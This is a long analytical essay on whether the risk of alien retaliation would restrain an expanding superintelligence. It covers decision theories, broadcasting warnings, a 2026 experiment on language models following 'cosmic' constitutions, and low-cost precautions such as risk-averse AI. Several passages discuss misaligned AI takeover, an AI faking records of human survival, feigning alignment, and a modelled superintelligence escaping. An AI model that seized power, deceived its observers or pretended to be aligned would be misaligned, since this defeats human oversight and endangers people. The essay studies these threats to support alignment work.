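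The strength of the argument depends on the AI's decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. An AI that followed it would spare humans if it expected this to prevent a war or gain it allies, but would have no reason to spare them once they stopped being useful.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would consider the best news if it learned it was going to perform it. Sparing humans might be good news, because it would suggest that the AI is the kind of agent that survives contact with others. But the AI might instead believe that ruthless agents survive more often, in which case killing humans would be the good news.

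Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. If an AI would benefit from a universe in which other AIs were restrained and trustworthy, it could help create one by sparing its own makers. The essay presents this as the strongest argument for sparing them. The argument depends on other AIs reasoning in much the same way, and on the AI caring about what they do.

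Causal decision theory is enough to make an AI fear retaliation, though, because an attack would be an ordinary effect of the AI's actions, and any competent planner would take it into account. The other decision theories matter mainly when nobody will ever see how the AI treated its makers.

The essay presents preservation as both a hedge that takes few resources and a signal of good character, but these roles conflict. If keeping humans alive takes almost none of the AI's resources, a ruthless AI would do it too, so observers would learn little from it. The essay compares this to a rich philanthropist who gives away a tiny fraction of a fortune for the sake of reputation. An AI could send a more convincing signal by giving humans a large share of its territory, but it would have less reason to do so if it were only hedging.

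AIs may not need such signals. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, suggests that AIs might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty. They might redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both sides trust. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AIs could respect each other's property while taking everything that belonged to humans. If our AI could inspect an alien AI and see that it didn't care about its own makers, our AI would have less reason to keep humans alive.

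The preservation essay replies that inspection is dangerous between strangers. An AI that allowed it would reveal its abilities and weaknesses, and a more advanced partner might show it a convincing fake in return. This is a reasonable objection to mutual inspection but a weaker one to a jointly built AI, since each side could supervise the construction without revealing everything about itself.

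The AI could also fake evidence about humans. It might kill them and fabricate records of happy lives, or alter their brains so that they always smiled for visitors. If observers expected this, they might not bother to ask for evidence, and the AI would gain nothing by keeping real people alive. The essay concedes that it has no strong response, beyond noting that an honest AI would want to invite observers and leave durable records. Turchin's figures suggest a better one. If keeping ten billion people alive takes less than one part in 100 billion of the inner solar system's solid material, faking their survival can't save more than that, and even a very small chance of exposure would outweigh the saving.

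But losing material may not be the main drawback of sparing humans, because they could be dangerous. They might build a second superintelligence, or side with a rival civilization when it arrived. An AI that planned far ahead might kill them early, before they became harder to control. Turchin argues that trying to kill everyone would increase resistance when the AI was most vulnerable, and that the AI could make itself indestructible instead. Humans would then pose little threat, so the AI could spare them.

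Other civilizations may also care little about humans. The essay compares humans' place in relations between civilizations to animals' place in relations between countries. Australia has opposed Japanese whaling and the mistreatment of exported Australian livestock in Indonesian abattoirs, but animals matter very little in its relations with either country. Similarly, two AIs negotiating over a border might barely mention the species that built them.

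Other civilizations could also reward the AI for keeping humans alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that about half of the people alive would die in an AI takeover, on average, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. It lists compensation from aliens as one reason a misaligned AI might spare people. The prospect of a reward could influence even an AI too strong to fear punishment.

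A hedge might also preserve very few people. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons Not to Preserve*, a reply to a later message in the style of Turchin's, accepts some of the arguments for keeping humans but says they don't require keeping nearly as many as are alive now. Turchin's own estimates support this. A small group would need a space base of a few thousand tonnes, and a few milligrams of advanced computer memory could store information about everyone. A reader of that later message, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, worried that such arguments reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of suffering, because they give an AI no reason to make the lives it preserves worth living.

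### Broadcasting a warning

Turchin's alien argument would be more credible if the aliens knew about the AI. In November 2025, *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposed telling them while humans still control the transmitters. The message would say that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and that nobody should run a program or build a machine from Earth's signals without first checking who sent them.

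The main purpose of the warning is to influence the AI. Before it tries to seize power, a misaligned AI has to weigh the chance of failure against what it would gain. Part of the gain could be spreading by radio to any civilization that ran its program. If the warning stopped civilizations from running it, the AI would have to send ships, which are slower, so a takeover would be worth less.

This effect would probably be tiny. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and continued cooperation with humans is worth 0.5. The AI should attempt a takeover if it is more than 50 percent sure of success. If the warning reduced the value of success by 1 percent, the threshold would rise to about 50.5 percent. A 1 percent reduction seems too high, because the radio route works only if somebody is listening and would be foolish enough to run the program.

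The message would also ask its recipients to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, and promise that humans would do the same for any AI they built. This is a simple form of the policy of preserving progenitors. A civilization might adopt the rule for its own benefit, since the rule would give its AIs a reason to treat it well. The essay adds that the message would at least become part of future AIs' training data and might lead them to take biological aliens more seriously.

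The essay suggests sending the message to the Andromeda galaxy, because civilizations near the Sun probably know about us already and more distant ones would have longer to prepare. The round trip for a message and reply would also take about five million years, so the AI couldn't quickly find out whether anyone had heard. However, this uncertainty is mainly a reason to keep humans alive in the meantime. The AI could still seize power and then wait for the answer.

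Readers questioned whether the message could reach Andromeda. One asked how large a receiver there would need to be, and nobody gave a figure. The Arecibo telescope's radar allows a rough estimate. Before the telescope collapsed in 2020, its radar beam was as bright as a source radiating 20 trillion watts in every direction. At Andromeda's distance, the beam would be about 1,500 light years across. A perfect receiver with a noise temperature of 10 kelvin would need a dish roughly 250 kilometres wide to pick up one bit per second. At that rate, a message of 10,000 characters would take about 22 hours. At Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, a dish half a metre wide would be enough.

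An advanced civilization could build the larger dish, but would have to point it at us at the right time and understand the message. The essay mentions CosmicOS, an artificial language meant to be understandable to anyone who knows physics and computing. The same reader suggested first checking whether human physicists who had never seen the language could decipher it.

Others objected that the message would reveal Earth's position to hostile civilizations. The essay answers that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to harm us almost certainly knows that something lives here. But signs of life don't reveal that a dangerous AI is coming, which is what a preventive attacker would want to know. If the message went out 20 years before the AI launched its probes, a civilization within 10 light years would have time to receive it and strike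 first with a weapon travelling at near light speed, but Andromeda is much too far away for that.

One reader thought the warning might make the AI hurry, since its targets would be using the time to prepare. How much the AI could gain by hurrying depends on how far away the target is. Anyone in Andromeda would have 280,000 years to prepare for ships travelling at 0.9c, so launching a century earlier would make almost no difference. But the same ships would reach a star 10 light years away only about 13 months after a signal sent when they left. If the warning went out a century before the planned launch, launching at once would cut the time that star's inhabitants had to prepare from about 101 years to about 13 months.

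Another reader pointed out that a public warning would give the AI an extra reason to pretend to be aligned. The essay concedes that aliens might distrust later messages from a friendly AI and that the project could make AI safety researchers look strange.

The essay also describes a possible "reverse dark forest", in which civilizations stay silent to keep dangerous AIs uncertain about who is out there. But an AI would see the same silence if the galaxy were empty, so silence could deter it only if it had another reason to suspect that somebody was there.

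### Tests on language models

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) reports experiments from early 2026 that examined whether language models would defer to cosmic norms when instructed to in a document. The models were among the most capable at the time, though newer ones have since overtaken them. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should cooperate with distant strangers who reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence about theirs.

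The experimenter began with a 37-clause set of principles based on one published by the AI company Anthropic for its models. Six simulated delegates then proposed amendments to each clause. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School and a representative of the cosmic host. A language model combined the amendments into "constitutions" for a superintelligence. One assumed a 10 percent probability that a cosmic host exists, and another assumed 90 percent.

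The models then faced 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they chose among an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first, and one that followed cosmic norms. The experimenter compared their choices with and without a constitution in the prompt, usually over three runs.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked the cosmic answer first 18 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so 3 to 7 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 did so 0 to 11 percent of the time. The Claude models mostly favoured human welfare, and the GPT models mostly favoured reducing suffering. Almost every model ranked the cosmic answer last in most cases.

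The 90 percent constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers to 35 percent, and the 10 percent constitution lowered it by 15 points. Under the 90 percent constitution, the share rose by only 3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4 for Opus 4.5 and 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic answer less often than before.

The experimenter also wrote a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare. It instructed the model to choose policies that would work well if many similar agents adopted them. The table shows how many percentage points each constitution added to the share of cosmic answers.

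| Model | 90 percent constitution | Policy-only constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

The models in the table moved further when the constitution didn't mention aliens, so they can't simply have been reacting to cosmic language in it. But the policy-only constitution also left out a rule that preventing severe suffering comes first. In one dilemma about trillions of suffering simulated minds, several models cited that rule when they abandoned the cosmic answer, so its absence may explain part of the difference.

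A separate test used questions about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle on which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. With the 90 percent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, compared with 12 for Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. The experimenter takes this as tentative evidence that Gemini was following the reasoning in the constitution. The OLMo model's answers moved away from evidential decision theory, which casts doubt on whether it understood the constitutions.

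Each condition had only 90 answers, from three runs of thirty dilemmas, so a change of 17 points is about 15 answers. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on that change would be about 13 points, and the 3-point change in Opus 4.6 could easily be chance. Language models also wrote the dilemmas and most of the constitutions, and there was no comparison with a scrambled constitution of the same length. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly gave the figure in the 10 percent constitution as 90 percent, even after the other models quoted the text.

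These tests are only indirect evidence about whether fear of retaliation would restrain an AI. They measured whether a model would follow a document that recommended deference, and nobody threatened the models or offered them anything to gain by expanding. A misaligned superintelligence might ignore any such document. The results are more relevant to a loyal AI, because its makers could try to instil deference. They could do this through training, which might work better than a prompt.

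The experimenter also had models discuss Bostrom's paper at length. They tended to advise against broadcasting to the stars or expanding aggressively, but their reasons were mostly about helping human civilization survive. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro that were given the whole paper ended up disagreeing. One recommended that a future AI be highly visible, so that others could see it was cooperative, and the other recommended that it stay inconspicuous.

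## What the risk adds to the case for alignment and restraint

The makers of an AI have many things to worry about besides retaliation, so they need some idea of how much weight to give it. They can estimate this by multiplying the probability of the harm by its size, which gives an expected cost. If an AI from Earth has started to expand, the expected cost of a response is

P(exists) × P(notices) × P(acts) × P(harms Earth) × V

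P(exists) is the probability that a capable power exists within reach, and each later probability is conditional on the earlier steps. V is the value that could still be lost, as a share of everything humans and their successors could have had if things had gone well.

For illustration, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a power exists, a 50 percent chance that it would notice the expansion and trace it to Earth, a 20 percent chance that it would then act, and a 50 percent chance that its action would devastate Earth. The chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The 20 percent covers both the power's motive and its willingness to accept the danger of acting. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the 10 percent is replaced with Vinding's one in a thousand for aliens near Earth, the chance of harm falls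 to 1 in 20,000.

The harm might also come very late, since a strike from 200 light years away can't land until at least 400 years after the launch. Economists usually discount later losses, and at a rate of 1 percent a year, a loss 400 years from now counts for about a fiftieth of the same loss today. Someone who thinks a life matters equally whenever it is lived would count the loss in full.

### How much is left to lose

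The table applies the same 0.005 to three kinds of AI. The values of V are also illustrative.

| Kind of AI | V | Expected cost of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, has killed everyone | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Misaligned, keeps humans alive | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Loyal and expansionist | 1 | 0.005 |

Human extinction would leave almost nothing of human value for a response to destroy. The remaining 0.01 accounts for the biosphere and a small chance of reviving humans from the AI's records. Since extinction is already a loss of 0.99, the possible response makes the disaster only about 0.005 percent worse. Anyone deciding whether to work on alignment can ignore a difference that small.

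Humans who survive a takeover still have something to lose. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a mild case. An AI that cares somewhat about humanity takes over without violence and leaves people a flourishing society on Earth, while it controls the resources outside the solar system. The table puts V at only 0.2 because these people have already lost most of the future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive at the time might put V close to 1, and the loss from retaliation would then be about as large as in the loyal case.

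Retaliation could destroy the most if the AI is loyal, because nothing else has gone wrong. Setting V to 1 assumes that the retaliation comes early or also reaches the colonies. A strike after four centuries might destroy Earth but miss thousands of settled systems, so someone who cared equally about the colonists would use a much smaller V.

The gap between the first and last cases remains even when the other numbers change a lot. If every power that existed were certain to notice, act and devastate Earth, the expected loss after extinction would be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, a fifth of the figure for the loyal AI. The order could reverse if established powers mostly left loyal AIs alone. The online essay *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes a policy that might have this effect. Humans would promise that any aligned superintelligence they built would act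 against AIs whose goals conflicted with their makers' values. If older civilizations had adopted the same policy, alignment would protect Earth from them, but the policy alone would not protect a loyal AI's neighbours.

Without such a policy, the risk of retaliation is mainly a reason for restraint in expansion. Making an AI loyal greatly reduces the loss, from 0.99 to 0.005 in the example. But retaliation, which hardly matters to humans when the AI isn't loyal, matters most when it is, so they would have a new reason to consider what the AI should be allowed to take.

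How much restraint this justifies depends on what humans would give up. Suppose that trying to take everything carries a 0.5% chance of losing it all, and that careful expansion would remove this risk. Careful expansion is then better if it provides more than 99.5% of the value of taking everything. It could easily do so for people who would be almost satisfied with a few thousand star systems. Someone who valued every galaxy equally would refuse to stop at one, but would still do better to leave up to one star system in 200 alone if that was enough to avoid retaliation.

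### What the backstop argument leaves out

According to the backstop argument, established powers would limit the damage a rogue AI could do to the cosmos. In the illustrative figures, the chance that a power exists, notices and acts is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 in 100. Suppose that a loyal AI from Earth would otherwise overrun ten inhabited worlds, that any action against it would save all ten, and that half of such actions would also destroy Earth. The possibility of a response then saves 0.1 worlds on average and destroys 0.005.

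Someone who counted all eleven worlds equally would hope that established powers exist, while someone who cared only about Earth would see them as a new danger with no benefit. Both would prefer that humans never launched the AI. For the impartial person, the possible intervention makes the launch only about 1 percent less bad, because nobody would intervene in 99 cases out of 100.

The possibility of other civilizations also affects how bad human extinction would be, depending on its cause. An online discussion, *Alien colonization of Earth*, starts from the idea that aliens might eventually settle the space that humans would have used. If the aliens valued some of the things humans value, such as fun and learning, less would be lost than if the space stayed empty. Aliens could still settle that space after an engineered plague, but a rogue AI would probably keep it for itself. This makes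 preventing an AI catastrophe more important than preventing a plague that kills the same number of people.

One commenter quantified this using an estimate by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, which relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours hypotheses under which more observers exist. By that estimate, other civilizations would eventually reach about 70 percent of the space that would still be free when something from Earth arrived, and the rest would stay empty. If aliens would use space as well as humans would, and a misaligned AI's use of it is worth nothing, then preventing an AI takeover saves all of this space. That is about three times as much as preventing a plague, which saves only the 30 percent that nobody else would reach.

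The commenter assumed that whoever takes a region first can hold it. If established powers had a chance b of driving the AI out and using the space well, preventing the takeover would be worth 1 − 0.7b, compared with 0.3 for preventing the plague. The ratio falls from 3.3 when b is zero to 2.2 when b is one half, and to 1 when b is one, which would remove this extra reason to prioritize AI. Retaliation doesn't affect this comparison because both disasters kill all humans. It would matter if a takeover left survivors, because the powers driving out the AI might kill them.

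Another commenter replied that many AI catastrophes might not block alien settlement. For instance, an AI might never spread beyond Earth, or it might trade with the newcomers. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a series of essays, develops the general idea. If other civilizations would fill most of space anyway, it matters less whether Earth also sends something out and more whether what it sends is aligned. One proposal in the series, called "Plan B", is to give early AI systems preferences against colonizing space, so that any misaligned ones would stay home. This would also greatly reduce the risk of retaliation, although that isn't part of the reasoning for it.

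### Arguments for building AI sooner

Fear of aliens can also be an argument against restraint. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that humans should speed up AI development as a precaution. If civilizations tend to build superintelligences, the older ones probably did so long ago, and any advanced civilization we meet will be an AI. It might destroy us out of fear, as in the dark forest, or to take our resources before we can use them. Humanity may eventually go extinct without a superintelligence of its own, but has at least a small chance of surviving if it builds one. Naudé concludes that slowing AI development or economic growth would increase the danger.

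This argument depends on when the aliens arrive, and Naudé cites Hanson's estimate that we would meet an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. By comparison, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a current plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group also wants AI companies to be more transparent, and power over AI to spread across more companies and countries.

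If a fatal encounter were certain to happen within the next billion years and equally likely in every decade, the chance that it would happen in the decade of delay would be 1 in 100 million. If the delay reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, that reduction would be a million times larger. A hostile power might be much closer than Naudé expects, but it would then probably be millions of years ahead of us. Having a superintelligence ten years earlier would help only if it reached the limits of technology quickly and the attack came during those ten years.

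Naudé's model also understates the risk of attacking another civilization. In the model, Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and a hidden civilization that hears the signal can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike always destroys Earth, which benefits the attacker by removing a possible future enemy, and no survivor or witness retaliates, so attacking is always the best choice. If the model were right, conspicuous expansion would be extremely dangerous. Naudé partly accepts this, repeating the advice of Baum and colleagues not to look like a rapidly expanding civilization, but also wants humans to become rich and advanced enough to expand into the galaxy. Humans could follow both recommendations only if they expanded slowly or hid their expansion well.

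A similar argument online is mainly a case for cooperation between humans and AIs, though it includes the concession that humans could fall behind in defence. The claim is that biological minds are useful allies because evolution has made them unpredictable to an alien enemy. Trust is also said to come only from a long history of living together, which newly arrived aliens couldn't offer, so an AI that destroyed or enslaved humans would lose something it couldn't quickly replace. The point about trust seems more convincing, since an AI could use random numbers to make itself unpredictable.

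Bostrom gives a different reason for haste, based on what a cosmic host might prefer. In Bostrom's analysis, the passage of time itself seems relatively unimportant to the host. A delay could change what kind of superintelligence humans build, but it is unclear whether the host would prefer the result. More time might help humans solve alignment, but building superintelligence earlier, with less spare computing power available, might make its growth less explosive and easier to manage.

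The remaining effect, the only one Bostrom considers both important and reasonably clear, is that delays tend to increase the chance that humans never build superintelligence. During a delay, humans might go extinct or a government might use AI to suppress dissent permanently. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead voluntarily stops to check its safety measures. Competitors will eventually catch up, which limits how long this pause can last. In the other, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium. This pause might become permanent, because public feeling could harden and regulators could gain power during those months.

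A host that wanted superintelligence would therefore object mainly to the second kind of pause. Bostrom adds that it might still want humans to solve alignment first, if the result was friendly to the host and the wait didn't make permanent failure much more likely. This advice falls far short of telling humans to race, and it applies only if there is a host with preferences about Earth. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 reply, argues that Bostrom's assumptions about the motives and reasoning of aliens and superintelligences need better grounding.

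### Whether opposite speculations cancel

Expanding might provoke alien retaliation, which is a reason for caution, but failing to expand might mean losing to a hostile neighbour, which is a reason for haste. These risks cancel exactly only if their probabilities and stakes are equal, and ignorance doesn't make them equal. Suppose someone puts the risk from expanding at 0.005 and the risk from failing to expand at 0.004. The difference favours restraint by 0.001, but either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so nobody knows which risk is larger.

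Some speculative arguments do nearly cancel out. Bostrom considers how delaying superintelligence would affect the computing power needed to run our world as a simulation. If the simulation stops on a fixed date, delay might save computing power, because the simulators would have fewer years with a superintelligence to simulate. If it stops when humans build superintelligence, delay would use more computing power, because the simulation would run longer. We have no evidence about which kind of simulation we might be in, so these effects give us no reason to hurry or to wait.

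The idea of a power that would retaliate against expansion has somewhat better support than the idea of one that would punish humans for expanding too slowly. Self-defence is an ordinary motive, so retaliation takes fewer assumptions about what the power wants than punishment for slowness, which would need a much more unusual motive. We still don't know whether either power exists.

The arguments also concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Naudé wants humans to have a superintelligence capable of defending them, and Bostrom's host wants them to build one eventually. The risk of retaliation is mostly a reason to control what the AI does afterwards. Humans could follow most of what each argument recommends by taking the time to build an aligned AI, using it to protect the solar system, and staying away from inhabited stars. The arguments still conflict over distant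 resources, because a civilization that waits may find that a rival has taken them and become too strong to resist.

Retaliation threatens the future of humans and their successors, as do nuclear war, pandemics and misaligned AI, so we can compare these risks directly. The objection to Pascal's wager, that tiny probabilities of enormous losses shouldn't guide what we do, has less force here because the stake isn't an arbitrary number that grows to make up for a low probability. If the probability of retaliation is 1 in 20,000, eliminating it would be worth as much as reducing the chance of extinction from another cause by 0.005 percentage points. Money that could achieve a larger reduction elsewhere would be better spent there.

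Turchin takes a similar view of the danger from aliens in general, calling the often-discussed risks of alien invasion and of attracting aliens with messages "minuscule". A critic of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* objected that the idea was whimsical science fiction, and that the money could save a life in sub-Saharan Africa instead. This is a good argument against a large programme to prevent alien attacks. It is much weaker against choosing the safer of two ways to expand when the safer one takes almost no extra resources, and it does not apply to a precaution that humans should take for other reasons.

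### Precautions that cost little

One such precaution is to give AIs resource-satiable goals. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends something close to this in order to prevent rebellions against humans. Developers would train AIs to value each additional dollar or computer less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The recommended ideal is the utility function

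u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's resources in dollars and α is its aversion to risk. If α is 0.01, utility is already close to its maximum at a few hundred dollars. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning the universe, and that humans have a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it if it cooperates. A promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

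The same function would make an AI cautious about retaliation. Suppose it already has resources worth w and could lose them all by expanding. Even unlimited success would add only e^(−αw) to its utility, so it should expand only if the chance of losing everything is below e^(−αw). With $1,000 and an α of 0.01, the threshold is about 1 in 22,000, so the 1 in 20,000 risk calculated earlier would be enough to keep the AI at home. It might still expand if it judged staying small to be more dangerous.

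Nobody knows whether trained caution would last when the stakes became astronomical. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* explains that developers can't let an AI practise on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope its caution carries over to large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* investigates the problem with Qwen3-8B, a small language model that the researchers trained to make cautious choices when little was at stake. Forethought also concedes that an AI almost certain of winning would rebel anyway.

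Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) recommends similar traits as a backup in case alignment fails, partly because of how a misaligned AI might deal with aliens. If it had diminishing returns to resources and no spiteful preferences, it might reach better agreements with other civilizations, some of which might share our values. These traits could restrain an AI without making it think about alien threats. That is an advantage because Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* warns against letting an AI model alien civilizations unless its makers are extremely confident that it is robust and aligned. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence might in effect create one inside itself, which could then escape.

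Humans could also expand slowly and in ways they could stop or reverse. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale settlement and resource extraction so that a country or company with a temporary lead can't make it permanent. A treaty could forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Its terms could expire unless governments renewed them, or take effect only once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. None of these suggestions depends on aliens existing.

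Waiting would put very little of the universe out of reach. A probe launched today could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year because space is expanding. Each year of delay therefore loses about one 5.5-billionth of the reachable volume, and a thousand years would lose about one part in 5.5 million. For someone who valued all galaxies equally, a thousand-year wait would be worthwhile if it reduced a 0.005 risk of losing everything by one part in 27,500.

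However, delay keeps everyone in one place, where a single disaster could kill them all. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* proposes banning interstellar travel until humans understand the risks that could destroy a galaxy and have governance that can guard against them. A reader replied that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light might make human extinction permanently impossible, since no disaster could reach them all. A few self-sufficient settlements around the Sun would protect against some of the same dangers without alarming distant neighbours, but not against a disaster that destroyed the solar system.

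Once probes have left, humans would find it very hard to recall them. If a probe is 100 light years away and moving at 0.9c, a recall signal from Earth needs 1,000 years to catch it, and by then the probe has travelled another 900 light years. At 0.1c the signal needs only 111 years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that each probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" strong enough to enforce a few basic rules in any colony the probe founded, and to stop the colony from launching probes without a copy of the nightwatchman. This is meant to prevent wasteful races for resources, attempts to destroy the universe, and the creation of vast suffering. Forethought thinks that punishing such acts afterwards, across millions of light years, would fail because the response would come too late.

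Humans could add a rule against entering inhabited systems, so that the machines would turn back without waiting for orders from Earth. But a bad rule might become permanent, and a fault shared by all the nightwatchmen could endanger every colony. Forethought therefore suggests delaying the first launches until people have thought carefully about the rules.

Finally, humans could search for other powers before they settle. Suppose the chance that a capable power exists is 10 percent, as above, and the search would have an 80 percent chance of finding it. If humans find nothing, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2.2 percent, and the estimated risk to Earth falls from 0.005 to 0.0011. If they do find someone, they know which stars to avoid. The search would be much less useful against watchers that were good at hiding, which are also the powers best placed to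 strike early.

Naudé also recommends more research into why we have seen no aliens, partly because it might reveal whether civilizations like ours usually survive. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several treaty clauses, including one that would allow travel beyond the solar system only for verified scientific purposes. Under such a clause, humans could send a few probes to examine nearby stars, without the self-copying machines and mining that a neighbour might see as the start of an invasion.
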